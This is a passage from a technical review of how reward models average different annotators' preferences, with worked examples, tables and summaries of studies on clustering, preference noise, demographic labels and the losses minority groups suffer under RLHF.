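The first term on the right doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero only at the mean. If dissatisfaction grows with plain distance instead, the best point is the geometric median, which has the smallest total distance to everybody.

Suppose that five people want answers of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 740 words. The mean is 200 words and the median is 70.

| Answer length | Total distance | Total squared distance |
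|---|---|---|
| 70 words (median) | 710 | 449,500 |
| 200 words (mean) | 1,080 | 365,000 |

The better length depends entirely on the curve. With squared distance, a person 540 words from the target pulls on it more than four times as hard as someone 130 words away. With plain distance, everyone pulls equally hard toward their ideal point, and the pulls cancel at the geometric median. This also makes the median harder to shift by exaggerating a preference.

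A minority's preferences can have no effect on the median. If just over half of a group share an ideal point, the median is that point, however far away the others are and however closely they agree among themselves. The mean moves part of the way toward them. So a developer who worries about members in the minority has a reason to prefer the mean, even if plain distance predicts individual choices better than squared distance.

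How consistently people choose can help to decide between the two curves. The winners of comparisons are not enough, because someone who always picks the nearer response does so under both. Suppose one pair of responses is at distances of 1 and 2 from a person's ideal point, and another pair is at 10 and 11. Under the plain-distance curve, the gap is 1 for both pairs, so the person should be equally consistent on each. Under the squared-distance curve, the gap is 3 for the first pair and 21 for the second, so they should be much more consistent on the second.

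This test assumes that the distances are meaningful. Chen and colleagues call it a strong assumption that ordinary distance between a language model's representations matches people's sense of similarity, so their model learns the mapping f from the comparisons.

### Compact groups

For this purpose, a group is compact if its centroid ranks most pairs of responses the way each member does. If the differences in features between responses are normally distributed and equally spread in every direction, a member whose vector is θ degrees from the centroid agrees with it on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of pairs.

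If half the members of a group have Ana's vector, (2, −1), and half have Ben's, (−2, −1), the centroid is (0, −1). This represents a dislike of lists and no preference about detail, although every member has a preference about detail. The centroid is at a 63-degree angle to each member's vector, so it matches each member's preferences on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A group with a single peak may also have no average member. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, showed this with body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel from a survey in 1950. He picked ten measurements that are useful for designing clothes, and counted a man as approximately average on one if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. That range takes in roughly the middle 25% to 30% of the men on most measurements. Daniels then applied the ten tests one after another:

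| Measurement | Men still average on every test so far |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men. Only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population, even though this band was wider than the earlier one. He concluded that the average man is "a misleading and illusory concept" as a basis for design.

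His result follows mostly from the number of measurements. If the ten measurements had been unrelated, the expected number of men passing all the tests would have been about 0.01. Large men tend to be large all over, so 143 passed the first three tests instead of the expected 82 or so, but this relationship was too weak for anyone to pass all ten. A preference vector can have thousands of entries, so almost certainly no annotator is average on all of them.

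But that matters less for preferences than for clothes. A jacket with the wrong sleeves doesn't fit, whereas a preference vector only has to put responses in the right order. Suppose the centroid is 1 on each of ten features, and every member is 1.5 on five of them and 0.5 on the other five, but which five differs from person to person. No member is average on any feature, yet each member's vector is only 27 degrees from the centroid and ranks 85% of pairs the same way, because the members' deviations are small compared with what they share. By contrast, Ana and Ben share only a dislike of lists, and their disagreement about detail is twice as large as that shared dislike.

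There is also an argument for using a central point that matches nobody's preferences. Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count, which ordinary preference training approximates, tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They add the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The centroid of a divided group has a similar appeal and weakness, although it averages scores instead of counting wins.

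### Meaningful coordinates

LoRe and similar methods build each person's preference vector as Vwᵢ, where the columns of V are the shared basis directions and wᵢ holds the person's weights. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that many choices of V and wᵢ make identical predictions. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and every wᵢ with R⁻¹wᵢ leaves all rewards unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹wᵢ) = Vwᵢ. More comparisons don't remove this ambiguity. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) proves a similar result for recommender systems, even with unlimited data.

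Means survive such a change. The mean of the new weights is R⁻¹ times the old mean, so multiplying it by VR gives back the same average reward. But k-means depends on distances between the weights, and R can stretch them. Take four annotators and multiply everyone's second weight by four, while dividing the second column of V by four to compensate:

| Annotator | Original weights | Stretched weights |
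|---|---|---|
| Dev | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Eva | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Finn | (1, 3) | (1, 12) |
| Gita | (7, 3) | (7, 12) |

With the original weights, the best split into two groups puts Dev, Eva and Finn together and leaves Gita alone. Its total squared distance to the centroids is 3.3, compared with 18.5 for pairing Dev with Eva and Finn with Gita. After stretching, the total for the pairs is still 18.5, but the total for the other grouping rises to 43.3, so k-means should now choose the pairs, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

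If the groups have equal weight, the averaged target changes too. In the original coordinates it is (4.17, 2.33) with the first grouping and (2.75, 2) with the second. Compare two responses, one of which scores 1 higher on the first basis function and 1.5 lower on the second. It wins by 0.67 under the first target and loses by 0.25 under the second. A choice of units that affects no prediction about any person has reversed the shared model's preference. (Weighting the groups by size would avoid this.)

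LoRe rules out this kind of stretching by requiring everyone's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, though other changes of basis remain possible if everyone's weights lie well inside those limits. Eldagla and colleagues drop the constraint so that two people can reward and penalise the same basis direction. They then report only quantities that R cannot affect, such as each person's full vector Vwᵢ. Clustering these full vectors solves the problem for R, but leaves the distances dependent on the units of φ. A more robust measure of the distance between two annotators is the average squared difference between their score gaps,

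average of (βᵢ·d − βⱼ·d)²

over typical pairs of responses. No linear change of coordinates affects this measure, because it compares scores directly. It does depend on which pairs the developer treats as typical.

Axes with the same name can point in different directions. Eldagla and colleagues built directions for six concepts by asking a language model to write contrasting texts, then repeated the process with another language model and the same instructions. The two directions for creativity had a cosine of 0.95, but the two for repetition had a cosine of −0.25, so they were partly opposed.

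While rerunning LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in its released code. The code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but rejected ones with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart without learning anybody's preferences. Correcting this cut accuracy on new comparisons from about 98% to about 59%. LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the bug had affected their published results, which casts doubt on the 71.0% accuracy they reported on PRISM.

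### Stability across prompts and over time

A single vector must describe each person's preferences across all prompts and days, apart from random errors that cancel out. No single weight on detail describes someone who wants detail in medical advice (+2) but brevity in small talk (−2). If half of their comparisons come from each, the fitted weight is 0, which is wrong for both, and a different mix of prompts would change it.

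A good remedy for this failure is to let preferences depend on the prompt. In a second version of Chen and colleagues' model, each person's ideal point is a weighted average of the same K functions of the prompt. The resulting score is linear in a person's K weights, so averaging people's weights still averages their scores for each prompt.

Changes over time are harder to deal with. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers put these cases in different categories. Nobody has much of a preference about a greeting, so those ratings contain no information about values. The neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating probably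 depends on which impression comes first. Of 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, they put 25 in the same category as the greeting and 14 in the same category as the neutral answer.

Averaging removes inconsistency only if errors are equally likely in either direction. They were not in PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, where annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

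*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. For 153 people, both the answers and the fitted models were less stable than the median, and these people kept changing how much importance they gave to the patients' features. Models trained on their choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher than models for the 147 people who were stable on both measures.

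Broad principles seem to last longer. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to participants in the PRISM study after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI model should behave. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is the best evidence that annotators have stable preferences to average. But people may tend to endorse their own earlier answer when they see it, and agreeing with a general statement is easier than making the same choice between two responses twice.

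When a person's vector changes, the developer has to choose which version to use. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. These people may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later vector better, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier one better. Averaging a person's sessions reduces random error, but it suits neither case. The researchers conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

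## Do real annotators fall into groups that a centroid can describe?

Grouping annotators is useful only if the differences between them are consistent across comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues looked for such differences in PRISM and Community Alignment, two large public datasets that record who made each choice, and found none that helped predict people's choices. Other studies have found consistent differences, but mostly in toxicity ratings and political opinions rather than in choices between chatbot responses.

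### Separating the shared part from the personal part

PRISM's participants talked to chatbots about topics that reflect people's values, and judged responses that initially came from 21 language models. A typical participant supplied 19 comparisons, and each prompt had only one annotator. Community Alignment is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and 2,582 prompts had at least ten annotators each.

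Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), builds each preference vector from a few shared basis directions, as LoRe does. It then splits annotator i's weights on those directions into two parts:

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ

The columns of V are the basis directions, Vw̄ is a preference vector for the whole population, and Vδᵢ is annotator i's departure from it. A maximum likelihood fit estimates all the parameters at once, with separate penalties on the lengths of the shared and personal parts. To measure what the personal parts contribute, the researchers set every δᵢ to zero and checked whether predictions of new choices got worse.

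The annotators tested didn't fall into such groups. The experiment used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 response pairs each (picking the best of four responses yields three pairs). RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model that supplied its features. The personal parts lowered this accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. Removing the penalty on the personal parts didn't help, and the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs showed no gain either. On PRISM, a participant's own vector predicted their choices no better than a vector fitted to another participant.

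The researchers also tried the method on 60 new Community Alignment annotators, keeping the shared part fixed and fitting only a personal part:

| Pairs from the new annotator | Accuracy of the shared part alone | Accuracy with a personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

If results like these held everywhere, k-means would be sorting annotators by the errors in their fitted vectors, and using one average for everybody would lose nothing. The average was fairly stable within Community Alignment. When the researchers split 941 of its annotators into two random halves and fitted a shared vector to each, the first half's vector predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own vector predicted 67.2%. But the average did not carry over from PRISM to Community Alignment, where PRISM's shared vector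 predicted only 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model.

### Would the method have found real differences?

A method that finds no differences may be too weak to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data with known differences. They invented 60 annotators, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All 60 judged the same pool of responses, and at least two annotators made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs. A single vector for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while vectors fitted to each annotator predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, an annotator's own vector was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting their choices than another annotator's vector.

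In another control, they altered the features of PRISM's real response pairs so that two groups of participants had opposite preferences along one direction. Adding this difference raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, with only 15 pairs per person. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong, simple difference.

These controls are easier than the real task. The simulated annotators never made a mistake, whereas real people often contradict themselves when they judge the same pair again. The features are another possible weakness, because they come from the last hidden layer of a reward model trained to give each response one score for everybody. Such training may not preserve qualities that people disagree about. The tests with simulated annotators show that the layer records ten concepts when a language model deliberately exaggerates them, but real responses may not exaggerate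 them. Eldagla and colleagues say the method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the features encode differently, so they do not conclude that individual preferences are absent.

### LoRe after correction

Correcting the formatting error in LoRe's code lowered its accuracy on PRISM from 98% to about 59%, which only matched the pretrained reward model. The original results had seemed to be good evidence for personal preference vectors. Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the code for LoRe's optional penalty, which is meant to keep its basis close to the reward model's scoring direction. The code took that direction from an unrelated matrix inside the network.

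Even with both errors corrected, LoRe scored about three percentage points lower on Community Alignment than the pretrained reward model. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised its data. RBD fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. This matters for clustering fitted vectors, because vectors that fit a person's past choices almost perfectly may be of little use for predicting the next one.

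### Responses too alike to reveal a preference

Comparisons can reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every response is secular, people's choices can't show which kind they prefer.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling often produces such sets. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, had 21 language models answer them, and classified the answers on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance and participation). When four responses were sampled from the same model, on average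 only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival response. When they asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested how much this matters for training. A language model acting as judge chose between responses to PRISM's prompts according to one of the four values, and the researchers fine-tuned models on its choices. These are the shares of comparisons that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won against its original version after training with DPO, when the same judge decided which response better expressed the value:

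| Value the judge favoured | Responses from one model | PRISM's responses from 21 models | Deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The judge had the same preferences in every column, so the differences come from the responses. Even 21 models produced less useful variety than one model given the right instruction.

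This could explain part of the null result on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues' control with real PRISM pairs doesn't rule it out, because they added the missing variation to the features themselves. It is a poor explanation for Community Alignment, though, where the personal parts also added nothing. Zhang and colleagues built that dataset with the instruction to produce diverse values, using it for three of the four responses in each conversation's first turn and all four in later turns.

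Inconsistent choices may account for some of what remains. If people repeat slight preferences only 58.6% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a perfect model of each person would predict about 71% of those choices. RBD's shared part predicts 67% of all choices in Community Alignment. For strong preferences the limit would be about 85%, which leaves more room for personal differences. RBD could also miss preferences that change with the prompt, since it uses one vector per person across all topics.

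Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that people want different things from chatbots. It covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts and chose among a default response, a balanced one and two from opposite ends of a value dimension. People's average choices varied widely on both dimensions within every country, but the countries hardly differed from one another. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's scores.

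Some of that spread must be noise. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, a person's score on each would be based on at most about seven choices. Even if people had identical tastes and were equally likely to pick each of the three written responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores also form a single peak around the balanced response, with no gap separating people into groups.

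### Types of people or a continuum

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that groups can predict judgements. The researchers had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form groups, the researchers took 100 profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everybody's ratings when each person was matched with the most suitable one. They tested the groups on people whose data they had not used in the search.

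Two groups worked well for DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and for OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys. They kept 60% and 51% respectively of the improvement in prediction that the model got from reading a person's own past ratings. Eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for everyone. Results were weaker for a hate speech dataset and for ValuePrism, a collection of moral judgements, where groups kept at least 20% of the improvement. (The "raters" in ValuePrism are about 4,000 values, rights and duties, not people.)

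These results could arise without distinct types of people. If raters varied along one dimension and followed a bell curve, splitting the curve in the middle and describing each half by its centroid would account for 64% of the variance. Four well-chosen groups would account for 88% and eight for 97%. Sorensen and colleagues' results for DICES look similar, although they measured prediction rather than variance, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Their two DICES profiles also describe opposite ends of one scale, from a high tolerance for offensive language to a strong reaction to negativity.

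Centroids can still summarise preferences that vary continuously, but the boundaries between groups are arbitrary. In the bell curve example, the two centroids lie 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Two people just either side of the boundary have almost the same preferences, yet they are assigned centroids 1.6 standard deviations apart.

The DICES result may also not carry over to the comparisons that reward models use. If a strict rater scores every response one point more toxic than a lenient rater does, their ratings always differ, but they agree on which of two responses is more toxic because the extra point cancels. A lasting difference in strictness would therefore show up in ratings but not in comparisons, which could be one reason why Sorensen and colleagues found groups and Eldagla and colleagues found no personal preferences. The value-profile study included choices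 between chatbot responses from PRISM, but only about 8,000, so the results were too noisy to settle the matter.

### What personal adapters share

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA adapters trained separately for individual users on tasks such as tagging films and categorising news. They identified the 32 directions that best summarised the adapters' changes to the model's weights for some users, then measured how much of other users' changes lay along them. Those directions, 0.8% of the available dimensions, captured between 54% and 68% of the squared size of the other users' changes, compared with 0.78% for random directions.

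Some of this overlap comes from the task rather than the users, since directions learned from random partitions of the data also captured a substantial share, though 14 to 21 percentage points less. Users can also share a direction and still disagree, because opposite changes lie along the same direction and cancel when averaged. The finding suggests that a few numbers can describe each person, which makes estimation easier, but it doesn't show that an average would suit them.

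Sui and colleagues found lasting personal patterns. For each request, they measured how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change a model's error, then ranked the directions by usefulness. The rankings for two requests from the same user had an average correlation of 0.15 for films and 0.40 for news, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 for requests from different users. But differences between one user's requests accounted for 83% of the variation for films and 61% for news, so one fixed vector per person would miss most of it. Their system first chooses shared components to suit the user's history and the current request, then fits just eight numbers for each user. On all twelve measures, it outperformed the alternatives they tested, including private adapters with 4.19 million parameters per user. However, these tasks have recorded answers for each user, so they may reveal personal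 habits more clearly than choices between chatbot responses do.

### Training on different groups' feedback

Even if individual vectors are too noisy to use, feedback from different social groups might still change a model in different ways. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in total. When several people rated the same response, their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

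The researchers fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. A language model then scored the results. These are the average differences across the seven models:

| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

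All three differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between models trained on women's and men's feedback. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. Models trained on their feedback probably scored lower because training on more lenient ratings changed the models less.

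People within each group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged for toxicity from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. A centroid for any of these groups would average over a great deal of disagreement, although we can't tell from five responses per person how much of it would last.

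Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining different people's ratings of the same response:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The comparison is not entirely fair, because keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per response. Requiring unanimity leaves only about 250 of the 1,761 responses, which alone could explain its poor result. Averaging and majority voting use similar amounts of data, so the gap between them is more informative. If three people rate a response's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2, so the dissenting rating still has some effect.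 The gap favours averaging over voting as a way to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't show that averaging served each group well, because the test didn't measure how closely a model matched any group's wishes.

### What demographic labels predict and what they miss

Demographic labels predict some judgements much better than others. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. Gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness.

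Demographic labels worked best for political opinions. In OpinionQA, Sorensen and colleagues found that knowing all of a person's demographic details improved predictions more than a value profile did, mainly because the details included political affiliation. Their method, which didn't use the labels, also produced one group made up almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. In the other datasets with demographic information, the labels added little. In DICES, people from every demographic category were spread almost evenly across the method's four groups, so a developer who sorted those raters by country or age would have averaged together people with quite different views of toxicity.

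*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes the value-profile groups as "far more predictive" than demographic groups of the same size. The original study compared them with one demographic attribute at a time, such as country, religiosity or ideology, and chose the most predictive attribute for each dataset. Two value-profile groups predicted better than country for DICES, and four predicted better than ideology for OpinionQA.

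Group labels can add little even when people choose their own group. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) selected 187 Reddit communities whose members were likely to value different answers, and trained reward models on votes for comments there. Adding the community's name raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% for communities about gender and sexuality, from 64.1% to 65.2% for history, and from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics. The gains for finance and science were 0.3 and 0.1 points. A post's wording often reveals its community, so the model may be able to infer the community without the name. The names still carried some information, because chatbots trained with them gave worse answers when given the wrong one.

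The main limitation of a group label is that it can't distinguish members of the same group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven language models the age, education, region and other details of 1,000 people, then asked the models to predict those people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. The details improved predictions for five of the seven models. The researchers also counted how often a model's answers were closer to the centroid of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. This happened 55% to 83% of the time for those five models, compared with about 50% when another group member's answers replaced the model's. Shuffling the group labels lowered the models' rates, so their tendency toward the centroid depended on the demographic details.

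Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but it can also result from predicting accurately with limited information. If a model knows only someone's group, the group's mean answer minimises the expected squared error. A model that always gave the centroid would be closer to it than almost every real person, while one that predicted each person perfectly would have a rate of zero, so the 50% baseline is not a target for good personalisation.

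Replacing the list of details with a conversation brought the average rate down from 66% to 44%, but the five models that had benefited from the list now predicted people's answers less accurately. Another language model had written these conversations from the same demographic details, so they contained no real evidence of what made each person different. When the test was repeated with 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of the four models tested moved away from the group centroids again. That test measured only the distance from the centroids, so it remains unclear whether the models moved closer to the people themselves.

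## What is lost when unlike groups are averaged?

Averaging the preferences of unlike groups causes several problems, which don't always occur together. Opposed preferences cancel out, larger groups outweigh smaller ones, and differences within each group disappear. The averaged target also doesn't show how much people disagreed, and a model trained on it tends to give more uniform answers.

### How much cancels

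The between-group variance measures how much of the groups' preferences an average discards:

V = Σ w_g ‖c_g − β̄‖²

Expanding the square gives Σ w_g ‖c_g‖² = ‖β̄‖² + V. The left side is the mean squared length of the centroids, so dividing V by it gives the share that the average loses. For the ten invented people in groups A, B and C, the mean squared length is 5.4, and the target (0.6, 0.6) has a squared length of 0.72. The difference, 4.68, is V, so the average loses 87%. If the feature differences between responses are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, squared length equals the average squared score gap between two responses.

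With two groups of weights w and 1 − w, V is w(1 − w)‖c₁ − c₂‖². Equal groups with Ana's and Ben's vectors lose 80%. Equal groups with opposite vectors lose everything, and training would leave the model unchanged. If 70% of people share a vector and the other 30% have its opposite, the target is 0.4 times the majority's vector. The loss is then 84%, but the target still ranks every pair of responses as the majority does, so the percentage doesn't show which group loses. The percentage can also include harmless differences. For example, two equal groups whose vectors point the same way, with lengths 1 and 3, lose 20% even though they rank all responses identically.

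Errors in the fitted vectors make V too large, because random differences between centroids are counted as disagreement. A developer can correct for this by splitting each group's comparisons into two random halves, fitting the centroids separately on each half, and replacing each squared distance with the dot product of the two deviations, (c_g − β̄)·(c′_g − β̄′). Independent errors then cancel on average. The correction matters most when each annotator counts as a separate group, since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal vectors on real chatbot data didn't help predict anyone's choices.

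V also leaves out differences inside groups. Running k-means with two groups merges B and C and lowers V from 4.68 to 3.18, although the target and the ten people stay the same. The missing 1.5 is now the average squared distance between people and their own group's centroid. A developer who reports only V can therefore make the loss look smaller by choosing broader groups.

### What each group gets

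Suppose the starting model produces the four combinations of detail and bluntness equally often, and λ, the weight of the drift penalty, is 1. These are the average scores that each group gives the model's responses:

| Group | Starting model | Model trained on the average | Model trained for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6 people) | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.49 |
| B (3 people) | −0.50 | −0.65 | 0.49 |
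| C (1 person) | −1.50 | −1.94 | −0.14 |

The training leaves B and C worse off. A gets less than half the improvement that its own model would bring, because cancellation has shortened the target to 0.85, compared with 2.24 for A's own vector. A short target has the same effect as a strong drift penalty. Weakening the penalty would fix this for A, but it would lower B's score further, toward −1, and C's toward −3.

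### How often a minority gets its way

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) criticize in detail the plain mean that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars. They imagine a population split into a minority, with share α, and a majority. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, both vectors have length 1, and the differences between outcomes point in every direction equally often.

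Let θ be the angle between the two groups' vectors and φ the angle between the majority's vector and the average. Each disputed pair of outcomes corresponds to a dividing line somewhere between the groups' vectors, and the minority wins when that line falls between the majority's vector and the average. It therefore wins φ/θ of the disputes, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

This gives the following shares of disputes that the minority wins:

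| Minority's share of the population | Vectors 60° apart | 120° apart | 150° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| 45% | 44.5% | 41.8% | 36.4% |

Under averaging, a minority always wins less than its proportional share. The shortfall is small when the groups mostly agree and grows as their preferences diverge, so averaging fails the minorities whose preferences differ most from the majority's.

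Counting disputes equally makes averaging look somewhat harsher on the minority than it is, because the minority wins the disputes where it has much more at stake than the majority. A minority that makes up a share α of the population wins when its score gap is more than (1 − α)/α times the majority's. This threshold rises as the minority shrinks, from 2.3 times for a 30% minority to nine times for a 10% minority.

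These figures assume that both groups report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also model the choice of what to report as a game between the groups. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can report one that brings the average back to the majority's true preferences. A stable outcome, where neither group gains by changing its report, exists only if θ is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), or about 155° for a 30% minority. In every such outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

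They consider two replacements for the mean, both of which remove the incentive to lie. If the median of each coordinate is used, the majority wins every dispute in this two-group model, even when everyone is honest. If one person is picked at random and that person's vector is used for everybody, the minority wins in proportion to its size, on average. The objection is that chance then decides an important question and everyone else's views are ignored.

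### An impossibility theorem from 2024

A theorem by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, puts a lower limit on what a group loses under ordinary RLHF with one reward model. The loss is the difference between the value of the training objective, judged by group u's own reward, for a model trained for u alone and for the shared model. With η_u for the group's share of the data, the theorem states that

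loss ≥ (m / 64λ²L) · ε(1 − η_u) / D²

D is the maximum length of a feature vector, and m and L are positive constants that depend on the features and the policy. ε is how much farther u's choice probabilities are from those of some reference group than the next most distant group's are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The limit rises when the group is smaller, its preferences are more unusual, or the drift penalty is weaker.

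The proof has three steps. Pooled training fits the mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. Choice probabilities change only gradually as the reward's parameters change, so if the mixture is far from group u's own probabilities, the fitted parameters must be at least ε(1 − η_u)/4D away from u's. Finally, a reward with the wrong parameters leads to a policy that is worse for u by an amount that grows with the square of the parameter error. (Combining the steps as described would give the square of ε(1 − η_u), which is a weaker limit than the one in the theorem.)

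For averaged preference vectors the corresponding result takes one line. With two groups, u and v, the target misses u's centroid by

β̄ − c_u = (1 − w_u)(c_v − c_u)

so the error is the distance between the groups times the other group's weight. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this. The comparison is with a model made for one group, and no single model can match that for two groups that want different things. The theorem puts a number on the cost of sharing a model, which any other rule for choosing the shared model would also have to pay in some form.

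The experiments show how quickly a pooled reward model abandons a minority. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different instructions, and Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the groups in the training data. These are the reward model's rates of correct predictions:

| Ratio of the groups | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
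| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

(At 1:1 the groups are the same size, so "larger" and "smaller" only tell them apart.) Most of the damage has occurred by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. At that ratio, predictions for the smaller group, a third of the annotators, are no better than a coin toss.

Their remedy is to fit a reward model to each group and repeatedly train the shared model for whichever group is currently worst off. On these two groups, the resulting model beat the starting model in 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. When the model was instead trained on pooled data with a 10:1 ratio between the groups, it won 55.1% of comparisons for the larger group and 45.1% for the smaller one. Each figure is based on about 50 instructions, which implies a standard error of roughly seven points.

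### A test of preference averaging from 2026

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF From Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared one pooled reward model with separate models for different kinds of rater. They simulated 60 raters, programming 20 to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. The researchers then used k-means to sort the raters into three clusters by the average embedding (a list of numbers summarising a text) and length of the responses they had chosen, and fitted a logistic regression as each cluster's reward model.

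| Raters | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The gap between the best and worst served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to the majority's dominance in the data, but all three groups had 20 members, so the experiment can't show this. The pooled model was also right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It apparently learned nothing useful about the raters as a whole, and a more capable reward model might have found qualities that all three groups liked.

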